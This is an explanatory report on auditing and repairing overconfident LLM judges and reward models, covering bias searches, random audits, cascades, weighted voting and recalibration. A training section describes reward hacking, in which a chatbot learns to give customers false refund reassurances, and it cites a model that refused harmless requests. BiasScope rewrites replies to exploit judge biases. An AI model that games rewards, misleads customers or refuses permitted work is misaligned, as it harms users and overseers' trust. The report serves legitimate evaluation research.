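*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) audits language-model judges by training a small model to estimate whether a person would agree with a judge's choice between two replies. The method extends a few human labels to similar pairs, and people then label the pairs where the small model's estimate is uncertain. This is uncertainty sampling based on the small model's uncertainty instead of the judge's, so people may still check verdicts the judge gave with confidence.

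AURA used about 101 human labels to raise GPT-5.4's agreement with people on 2,949 coding comparisons from 63.9% to 67.2%, a gain of about 97 correct verdicts. Checking 101 verdicts at random and correcting the wrong ones would fix about 36. Four standard methods, each given 590 labels, lowered agreement.

The choice of items seems to contribute little to the gain. With another judge, picking items at random reduced the gain only from 3.3 to 2.8 points. In a version that left part of the model untrained, random picks did better than selected ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from extending labels to similar pairs. The study doesn't report how many of the corrected verdicts were confident errors.

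*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) creates test cases instead of sampling existing verdicts. A language model rewrites the worse reply in a pair to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. The judge explains its choices, and the language model uses the explanations of the wrong ones to identify further biases. The method keeps a new bias if replies rewritten to exploit it raise the judge's error rate on a separate benchmark. It found 48 biases in the smallest of three related Qwen judges and 19 in the largest, including a preference for novel information.

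Across seven judges, the biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. This figure probably overstates their effect, because the researchers used the same benchmark to select the biases and to measure them, and kept any bias that raised the error rate at all. The method is better for suggesting groups of replies the shop could check, such as those with surprising details, than for estimating how often the shop's scorer fails.

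Similar searches exist for reward models. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to search for variants of replies that the model ranks wrongly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six suspected biases from 50 scored pairs, including a preference for polished language. Both papers use their findings to retrain the models.

### A random audit of accepted verdicts

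The simplest alternative is to draw verdicts at random from those the shop accepts without review. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an error rate of 2%, 149 checks raise this chance to 95%.

| Confident verdicts that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
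| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The shop's scorer was wrong on 20% of its confident verdicts, so 14 checks would probably have exposed the problem. The calculation requires no grouping and no assumption about the cause of the errors.

If n random checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 149 clean checks, the shop could be fairly sure that no more than about 2% of its accepted verdicts were wrong, which could still mean about 200 errors among 10,000 accepted verdicts.

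*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of this kind for a cybersecurity benchmark. Two rounds of checks by language models had agreed on 1,400 tasks. People rechecked 90 of these without seeing the models' labels and found two mistakes. Both were in a group that the researchers had oversampled, so weighting by group size lowered the estimated error rate from 2.2% to 0.85%. In another group, about 40 checks found no mistakes, but with so few checks the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 7.5%.

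Even a calibrated scorer makes some confident errors, so finding one doesn't prove that a scorer is overconfident. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette therefore search for overconfidence, whereas earlier methods looked for individual errors. The shop can use its random sample both to find errors and to check for overconfidence, because the sample also gives an estimate of the scorer's error rate at high confidence.

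### Dividing a labeling budget

A grouped search helps more when errors are concentrated in a few groups. Suppose the shop has 10,000 accepted verdicts in 20 equal groups, 200 of them are wrong, and it can check 300. A random audit would find about six errors. The shop could instead check five verdicts from each group, then check 200 more from the group that looks worst. If one group contains 150 of the errors, the first pass has an 83% chance of finding at least one of them. If the shop then picks that group, the remaining checks will find about 60 more. If the errors are spread evenly, the same plan finds about six, the same as the random audit. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) likewise found that directed auditing gains more when groups differ and little when the data are uniform.

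The random audit should therefore come first. If it finds several similar errors, such as mistakes in scoring refund replies, the shop has a reason to search that group. If the errors look unrelated, it is safer to spend the money on more random checks. When dangerous cases are too rare for either method to find, as hate speech was, it is worth paying people to invent difficult cases.

Uncertainty sampling is the best of these methods for correcting as many verdicts as possible, as long as low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often. It also suits a shop that wants training examples. But the shop already reviews its doubtful verdicts, so labeling more of them would add little to what its staff find. Extra labels would be more useful on accepted verdicts, where nobody is looking for errors.

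The shop must keep the results of a directed search out of its error rate, because the search targets errors. It should also fix the size of the random audit in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* warns that the usual guarantees may fail if auditors use the results so far to decide when to stop, and it offers a method that accounts for such stopping.

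## What does a confident but wrong scorer cost the systems that rely on it?

The shop's staff review only the scorer's low-confidence verdicts, so the scorer and the staff form a simple cascade. The harm from overconfidence is easy to work out in a cascade because whether a verdict is reviewed depends only on its confidence.

### Four scorers in a cascade

Suppose the shop puts 1,000 replies through each of the four imaginary scorers from earlier and accepts every verdict with a confidence of 0.9 or above. A review costs $1 and always finds the right answer. An error that gets through costs $5.

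| Scorer | Confidence | Accuracy | Sent to review | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 | 50 | $250 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| C | 95% | 60% | 0 | 400 | $2,000 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |

From the shop's side, A and C look the same. Neither generates any reviews, but C lets through eight times as many errors.

Because B is underconfident, the shop pays for 1,000 reviews, 900 of which only confirm B's verdict. If B's confidence matched its true accuracy of 90%, the shop could accept every verdict, and the 100 errors would cost $500, half as much as the reviews. The shop would also soon learn from the reviews that B is more accurate than its confidence suggests.

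C's overconfidence costs $1,000, the difference between its total and D's. It produces no such evidence because nobody checks anything, so the shop would learn of the errors only from complaints. A customer who believes a refund is on its way may not complain for weeks.

The best cutoff depends on the two costs. Accepting a verdict saves money if its chance of being right is above

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

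which is 80% here, so a cutoff of 0.9 is cautious. If an error cost $10, the break-even point would be 90%, and B's reviews would be worth exactly what they cost. The formula needs the true chance of being right, however. C's reported 95% passes either test, while its true 60% fails both.

### A cascade that saved money

Real scorers' confidence varies from item to item, so a cascade can accept some verdicts and pass others on. Li and colleagues tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, comparing the decision model Jev with 16 other judges on 5,172 judgments, mostly choices between two replies and checks of an answer against evidence. Their main comparison was with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. Each model was right on 92.5% of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a broad test of choosing the better reply. On the harder pairs in JudgeBench, Jev was right 78.6% of the time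 and GPT-6 93.1%.

In the cascade, Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. If the resulting confidence reached a cutoff, they accepted Jev's verdict. Otherwise they used the verdict of GPT-6, which was not given Jev's. Using 96 labeled pairs, they chose the lowest cutoff that kept the cascade within two percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy. That cutoff was 0.9, and they did not change it when they tested the cascade on 1,610 other pairs.

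| Pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41% |

The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7), at 41% of the cost. The pairs it passed to GPT-6 contained 85% of Jev's errors. Of the roughly 1,100 verdicts it accepted from Jev, about 22 were wrong.

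A cascade can beat its stronger judge. This one uses Jev's verdict on the accepted pairs and GPT-6's on all the others, and Jev was right on about 15 more of the accepted pairs than GPT-6 was.

The cascade's lead in accuracy is less certain than its savings, because it depends on RewardBench's labels. In a subset of 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-6 and Jev disagreed on 29. A member of the team judged those 29 without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts, and sided with GPT-6 on 17 and Jev on five. With better labels, the cascade's lead might shrink or disappear. It is safer to conclude that the cascade roughly kept GPT-6's accuracy for less than half the price.

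The method for choosing the cutoff also failed once, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger judge. It gave a cutoff of 0.7, at which the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the cutoff came from that benchmark. Li and colleagues therefore added a margin for chance, accepting a cutoff only if a pessimistic estimate of the loss in accuracy stays within two points. In simulations with about 100 labels, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

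They then ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sources, where Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The stricter method gave cutoffs of 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

### When the first judge is confidently wrong

The cascade worked because Jev was usually unsure when it was wrong. When it judged each pair once, only 21% of its RewardBench errors and 12% of its JudgeBench errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 41% and 25% of GPT-6's. On JudgeBench, however, Jev's confident verdicts were wrong more often than GPT-6's (6.5% against 2.0%), because Jev made many more errors there in total.

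Li and colleagues also tried other cheap judges in Jev's place, choosing a cutoff for each in the original way. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3 Flash reduced accuracy, as scorer C does. The cascade accepted 80% of its verdicts and was 4.4 points less accurate than GPT-6. GPT-4.1 mini kept spending high, as scorer D does. The cascade accepted only 8% of its verdicts, so it lost just 0.7 points but cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone.

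Jev's confidence was less reliable when the wrong reply was more elaborately written than the right one. On such pairs, its error-ranking AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two replies had the same style. Of its verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or above, 7.9% were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the right reply was the more elaborate one. A cascade that sent pairs with confidence below 0.9 to GPT-6 would have been one point less accurate than GPT-6 alone. A cutoff of 0.99 would have closed that gap, but would have sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6.

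The judges' confidence was useless when they had to find hallucinations in general prose without a source to check against. Jev was right on 53.5% of 200 replies, where guessing would score 50%, yet its confidence averaged 91%. Its AUROC was 0.498. Passing the replies to GPT-5.4 would hardly have helped, since it was right on 56% with an average confidence of 96%. Both models were close to scorer C on this task. The shop's scorer could be in the same position if it had to judge the refund reply without the payment records.

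Even a good cutoff cannot fix errors that both judges make. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 also misjudged 15 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong, so sending those 15 to GPT-6 could not have corrected them.

### Votes weighted by confidence

Instead of passing doubtful items on, the shop could ask several judges about every item, weight each vote by the judge's confidence, and choose the verdict with the highest total. This is the simplest form of confidence-weighted voting, which Tian and colleagues used as a baseline for their fuser.

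Suppose scorer C rates the false refund reply honest with 95% confidence, and several calibrated judges rate it dishonest with 60% confidence. C is also right only 60% of the time, so its vote should count no more than any of theirs. How many judges C can outvote depends on the weighting formula.

| Weight of each vote | C, at 95% | A judge at 60% | Judges C can outvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
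| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Square root of confidence | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Confidence divided by entropy | 4.79 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Log-odds of confidence | 2.94 | 0.41 | 7 |

Tian and colleagues also tested weights based on the square root and on entropy. Entropy is low when a judge puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, so dividing by it gives extremely confident verdicts much more weight.

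Log-odds are the right weights for calibrated judges whose errors are independent, but they are also the most sensitive to overconfidence. If C calls a reply honest and two of the other judges disagree, adding the log-odds gives an 89% probability that the reply is honest. Correcting C's confidence to 60% lowers that probability to 40%.

Plain confidence weights are safer when there are only two verdicts. Each vote is then worth between 0.5 and 1, so one judge can never outvote two who agree. With more options, a vote can be worth less than 0.5. On a five-grade scale, one judge at 95% confidence outvotes two who agree on another grade at 45% each.

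Weighting by confidence can still help when all the votes come from the same model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question in eight classification tasks 16 times, and confidence-weighted votes beat a simple majority. A model's general overconfidence inflates all its votes to a similar degree, so weighting only requires the model to be more confident in its better answers. Weighting helps more when confidence tracks correctness better. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models with almost equal accuracy on single answers, and found that one gained consistently more from weighting for this reason.

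When the judges are different models, it is safer to weight them by their tested reliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tried this with three strong models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Overconfident errors fell from 3.42% under a majority vote to 2.34%, with similar accuracy. Another weighting scheme reached 2.35%, so the exact weights probably mattered much less than combining probabilities instead of counting votes.

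Weighting judges better does little to correct errors they share. Kohli weighted nine judges by accuracy and tried other established methods, but the best stable one closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

### Rewards for training another model

A confident but wrong scorer can do more damage when it supplies the rewards for training a chatbot than when it is part of a cascade, where its errors don't change the replies it is given to score. Training teaches the chatbot to produce more of the replies that score well, including those that were scored too high.

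Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model's scores as the rewards. A penalty usually discourages the chatbot from moving too far from its original behavior. If r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome of training is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the shop's chatbot tells customers the truth about late refunds 95% of the time and falsely reassures them the other 5%. The scorer gives the truth a reward of 0.60 and the false reassurance 0.95. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a false reassurance by e^3.5, or about 33, so false reassurances rise from 5% to 64% of replies.

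This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without getting better at its task. A scorer's record before training is a poor predictor of reward hacking, because the replies the scorer overrates may be rare at first. Even a calibrated scorer is vulnerable, because training shifts the mix of replies toward those the scorer overrates.

One possible defense is to lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a standard reward model returns a single number and no principled measure of uncertainty. They propose using a range of possible rewards for each reply, which could come from several reward models, and derive a cautious way to combine them:

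effective reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Suppose four of five reward models give the false reassurance a 1 and the fifth gives it a 0, while all five give the truth 0.7. A plain average favors the false reassurance, 0.8 to 0.7. With β at 0.1, the formula lowers the false reassurance's reward to 0.16 and leaves the truth's at 0.7. But if all five models give the false reassurance a 1, its reward stays at 1. The formula reduces rewards only where the models disagree, so it doesn't protect against an error they all make.

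Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that acting on uncertainty helped, but they were limited. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and reduced the reward where that uncertainty was high. This penalty curbed reward hacking better than existing methods did, if it was a suitable size. In two published examples, a chatbot trained with a standard reward model refused harmless requests, while the one trained with the penalty answered them.

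*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking, but the result comes from GridWorld, a simple simulated environment, so it is weak evidence about chatbots. Both methods also depend on the reward model being uncertain where it is wrong. If the reward model confidently gave high scores to false reassurances, the uncertainty penalty would barely reduce their reward.

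### People who follow confident advice

When a person makes the final decision, the scorer's confidence can still affect the outcome by changing how closely the person checks. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from an experiment that varied an AI's confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. In the experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photo showed, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

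People followed 41% of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, compared with 28% of the calibrated AI's. Advice from the calibrated AI raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while advice from the overconfident one raised it by only 7.2. Underconfidence reduced the gain by about as much. It led people to reject more correct advice, and their accuracy rose by 6.5 points. Only 26% of the people who worked with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident.

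In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and got feedback on its answers. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

This is another reason to hide the scorer's verdicts from the shop's reviewers, just as GPT-6 never saw Jev's.

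A confident tone can discourage people from checking a model's reasoning, even when the model doesn't state its confidence as a percentage. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one explanation of a model's moral judgment and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the judgment and their trust in the model hardly changed with the tone.

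These percentages seem to include explanations that had no error, because people detected about 58% of the errors in the flawed ones. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured the effect of wording alone. They showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. On average, participants relied on about 65% of the strongly worded answers.

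The researchers multiplied this reliance rate by how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o in English, these rates were 66% and 11%, so the expected rate of relying on a wrong answer when the model sounded certain was about 7.5%. In Japanese it was 11.7%, partly because people relied more on strong wording. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the reliance rates don't depend on the model's accuracy.

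In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge, so readers had no verbal warning of the error. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64%) than unhedged ones (40%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

Hedges help if they appear on the wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which an AI chose pieces based on a person's descriptions. People who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell them from the right ones. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece and expressed doubt about roughly half of the wrong choices. They accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

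The researchers had used the answer key to decide where to put those hedges, which a real system can't do. When they placed the hedges using the model's uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at spotting errors, people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

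## Where should refinement effort go?

The easiest fix for a confident but wrong scorer is to stop trusting its confidence, and that should come first. Most of the remaining loss comes from wrong verdicts, which only better information or a more capable scorer can reduce. The table shows how much recalibration would save for the four imaginary scorers if, as in the last section, a review costs $1 and an accepted error costs $5.

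| Scorer | Brier score now | Brier score once recalibrated | Cost of 1,000 verdicts now | Cost once recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, confident and correct | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | $250 | $250 |
| B, accurate but uncertain | 0.18 | 0.09 | $1,000 | $500 |
| C, confident but wrong | 0.3625 | 0.24 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| D, uncertain and inaccurate | 0.24 | 0.24 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The shop can leave A alone. It should recalibrate B and then accept its verdicts. D's confidence is already correct, so any money spent on D should go toward making it more accurate. C needs both recalibration and better accuracy, because recalibration alone would only make it like D.

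### When overconfidence costs nothing

A better Brier score saves money only if it changes what someone does. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the cost of miscalibration for decisions with two options. For the shop, which either accepts a verdict or reviews it, their formula becomes

loss per verdict = cost of an error × |true accuracy − break-even accuracy|

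if correcting the confidence would change the decision, and zero if it wouldn't. The break-even accuracy is 80% at the shop's prices. C's loss is $5 × (0.80 − 0.60), or $1 per verdict, and B's is $0.50, which matches the savings in the table. A scorer that reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its loss is zero because the shop should accept its verdicts either way.

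In the audit, the shop's own scorer was right in 80% of its verdicts at 0.9 or above, so accepting those verdicts costs about as much as reviewing them. If an error cost $10, reviewing them would be clearly cheaper.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the formula on six language models that detect hate speech, using 14 datasets and 11 cutoffs. The formula's estimates closely tracked the benefit of recalibrating (r² of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit), while expected calibration error hardly predicted it. An evaluator choosing which scorer to repair should therefore start from the decision that each scorer's output informs, rather than ranking the scorers by calibration error.

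### Ranking the candidates

A company with several scorers can compare possible repairs with a simple sum:

net value = number of verdicts × saving per verdict − price of the repair

Suppose the shop uses B for 10,000 verdicts a month and C for 1,000. Correcting B's confidence saves $5,000 a month and correcting C's saves $1,000, so B should come first even though C is much less accurate. If C judged only 100 replies a month, the savings would take two months to cover the $200 cost of labels.

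The cost of an error can reverse this order. If each of C's errors cost $50 and the shop still accepted everything above 0.9, the shop would lose $20 per verdict from C, compared with $1 for a review. Correcting C would save $19,000 a month.

The saving should include only loss that the repair can recover. Recalibrating D would recover nothing, however many verdicts it gives. Making D as good as A would save $750 per 1,000 verdicts, so a $10,000 retraining project that achieved this would pay for itself after about 13,000 verdicts.

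### Repairing a confident but wrong scorer

The shop should first stop accepting C's verdicts automatically. Without any recalibration, this lowers the cost of 1,000 verdicts from $2,000 to $1,000, which is the whole saving in the table. Each review also produces a label.

Next, the shop should use those labels to recalibrate the scorer. This will show whether the shop can safely accept any verdicts again. It can use Platt scaling, c′ = σ(a × logit(c) + b), with the a and b that minimize log loss on the labeled verdicts.

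Platt scaling can be too rigid if a scorer is overconfident in only one of its verdicts. Suppose the shop's scorer gives each reply a probability p of being honest. When p is 95%, only 80% of the replies are honest. When p is 50% or 5%, p is correct. Platt scaling can match any two of these three points but not all three. If it matches the two extremes, it lowers the correct 50% to 31%.

Beta calibration adds a third number:

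p′ = σ(a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + d)

With a = 1.20, b = 0.27 and d = 0.65, the formula turns 95% into 80% and leaves 50% and 5% where they were. If a and b are equal, it reduces to Platt scaling. The extra flexibility makes the formula more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample, so the shop should test it on labels it didn't use for fitting.

These formulas need few labels because they have few numbers to estimate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) recalibrated a decision model with Platt scaling and found that about 100 labels were enough to reach its best quality.

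The third step is to use the error-ranking AUROC to check whether the scorer tends to be less confident in its wrong verdicts. If the scorer resembles F, whose confidence was too high but higher on its better verdicts, recalibration makes it like E. The shop can then accept the quarter of verdicts that are right 90% of the time, and the cost falls from $1,000 to $875. If the scorer has about the same confidence in every verdict, as C does, staff must keep reviewing all of them.

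Even then, the shop may be able to recalibrate by topic. Suppose C is right on 90% of delivery replies, which make up a quarter of the total, and on half of the others. If the shop fits a separate confidence for each group, C also becomes E. Lumping such groups together causes what Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss, which ordinary recalibration can't reduce. In their hate-speech tests, recalibrating by group improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration but less than fine-tuning.

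They also found that improving the recalibration formula soon stopped helping. Isotonic regression, one of the simplest methods, produced larger gains than the more elaborate ones and ran at least ten times as fast. Retraining the model's last layer or training a second model on top of it produced even larger gains, but the second model could take ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The models tested were text classifiers, so the figures may not apply to language-model judges.

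### Rubric, context, retraining or replacement

To fix the verdicts themselves, the shop needs to know why they are wrong. It could take 30 of the scorer's errors and, for each one, give two people exactly what the scorer received, including the grading instructions.

If the two people disagree, the instructions are probably unclear, and the shop should rewrite the rubric before buying more labels. If they agree but repeat the scorer's error, or if they can't decide, the input is probably missing information. Adding it can have a large effect, as it did when Wu and Xiao supplied missing definitions. If both people easily get the right answer, the scorer can't use the information it has, and the shop should consider replacing or retraining it.

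Replacing the model usually takes less work to test, because the shop can run a rival model on the items it has already labeled. With 200 labels, it can detect only a large difference between the two models. Retraining requires access to the model and usually many more labels. Any of these changes can alter how confidence relates to accuracy, so the shop must recalibrate afterward and recheck its cutoff.

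### Keeping weak judges

Another option is to keep C and combine it with other judges. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that keeping only the most accurate judges, as is usually advised, is a mistake when the goal is a reliable probability and some labels are available.

The argument starts from log-odds weights. A judge that is right with probability p gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

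A judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so its vote for "honest" counts as evidence for "dishonest". Because there are only two possible verdicts, reversing the second judge's votes would make it right 70% of the time, so it is just as informative as the first. Only a judge that is right half the time has a weight of zero.

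Suppose the 70% judge calls a reply honest and the 30% judge calls it dishonest. Both votes are evidence that the reply is honest. If honest and dishonest replies were equally likely beforehand, the weighted votes give an 84% probability that this one is honest, whereas a majority vote would be tied.

Adding the weights is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is known. Five copies of the 70% judge always agree, so they provide no more information than one, yet adding their weights gives a probability of 98.6%. Recalibrating the total can correct some of this excess confidence, but it can't add information the judges don't provide.

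Li tested the idea on four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two replies. Li used half of the labels to fit the judges' weights and a beta calibration of the total, and the other half to test the result. The table shows log loss, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Judges | Five most accurate | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
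| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

With beta calibration, the full panel of judges did better than the five most accurate judges alone on every benchmark. Without it, the five did better. On JudgeBench, they were right on 79% of pairs, compared with 74% for the full panel.

But these results are suspiciously good. In one test on JudgeBench, beta calibration raised the panel's accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%. Beta calibration only converts one number into another, so it can't add information about which reply is better. Most likely, nearly all the labels were the same, so the formula could get almost everything right by favoring that label.

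Isotonic regression's results also suggest that the labels were one-sided. Its log loss was 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the loss from always giving the right answer the maximum permitted probability, 99.9%. Li attributes this to memorizing the labels used for fitting, but that shouldn't help on separate test items. If the labels were one-sided, the experiment shows little about whether weak judges help.

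The theoretical argument is sounder. If someone knew the exact probability of each verdict given any combination of votes, an extra vote could never make the expected Brier score or log loss worse, because they could always ignore it. In practice, people have to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels. Two of the LLMBar judges were right only 41% and 45% of the time, and with about 210 labels, 45% is hard to distinguish from 50%. Keeping only the ten most accurate judges was slightly better on that benchmark. One LLMBar judge gave a readable verdict on only 54% of items. Li recommends reviewing judges whose verdicts are readable less than 90% of the time and removing those that are reliably worse than chance, although in theory a reliably wrong judge is useful.

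Other evidence on large panels is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and estimated that these were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. On one dataset in Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge was right on 84.2% of items, compared with 77.7% for a majority vote of all nine judges.

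The shop can settle the question for its own judges by fitting the weights with and without C and comparing log loss on held-out labels. It should keep C only if C lowers the loss by more than chance could explain.

### Correcting an average without correcting a verdict

Sometimes the shop doesn't need to know which replies are dishonest, only how many. It can then correct the scorer's average even if it can't repair the scorer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

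true share honest = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of honest replies the scorer approves, and specificity is the share of dishonest replies it rejects. The shop estimates both from labeled replies. Jain and colleagues used this equation for chatbot feedback, and here it is solved for a single judge.

Suppose the scorer approves 90% of honest replies and catches 70% of dishonest ones. If it approves 72% of a chatbot's replies, the corrected estimate of the honest share is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 70%. The uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. Uncorrected figures also understate differences between chatbots. If one chatbot is honest 50% of the time and another 95%, the scorer approves 60% and 87% of their replies, so a 45-point difference looks like 27 points.

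After this correction, the false refund reply is still labeled "honest" with 95% confidence. The corrected average can help the shop choose a chatbot, but staff can't use it to work out which customers to call.

The correction also saves fewer labels than it seems to. With 100 honest and 100 dishonest replies to estimate the scorer's error rates, the 95% interval around the 70% estimate would be about ±8 points, even if the scorer judged a million replies. Labeling 200 random replies and ignoring the scorer would give about ±6 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* similarly found that none of the judges it tested was yet accurate enough to beat human labels alone on the same labeling budget. Kohli cites a related proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than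 half.

The formula takes less work if the shop can reuse error rates across many chatbots. It remains valid when the share of honest replies changes, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reuse requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every model. A chatbot that lies more subtly would break that assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a judge's results on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, using a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Those rates came from pairs that included AI reviews, and the paper acknowledges that they weren't tested on pairs of human reviews.

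The correction fails when a judge is barely informative. If sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and small sampling errors produce large changes in the estimate. It also fails when a judge reports no problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in a live customer-transaction system and reported a failure rate of 0% in one batch. Without human labels, that 0% puts no limit on the true failure rate.

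### Training for calibrated confidence

Recalibration adjusts a scorer's confidence after training. Developers can instead reward a model for calibrated confidence while training it. Damani and colleagues did this by subtracting a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence, c, from the usual reward, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = y − (c − y)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². A certainly wrong answer given at 0% confidence avoids the penalty but gets a reward of zero. Log loss doesn't always favor the answer most likely to be right, because its penalty has no limit. With log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or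 −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a certainly wrong answer at 0% confidence.

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated miscalibration on the training task, but on six other sets of questions it only roughly halved calibration error, to 21 points. The error-ranking AUROC rose from 0.54 in the original model to 0.68, so the confidence also became more useful for finding errors.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains one obstacle to this kind of training. A model learns only from the confidence levels it tries, and the three models in the study stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. In one training run with the Brier penalty, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly moved between a few high confidence levels.

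The remedy is to show the model examples with a wide range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning starts. For each question, the researchers collected 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share that were right and that answer's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 60% were right, a right answer got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They used equal numbers of examples for each target. On mathematics, this lowered the final calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On other kinds of questions, calibration error fell from 31 to 18 points, which still left the model badly calibrated.

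*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

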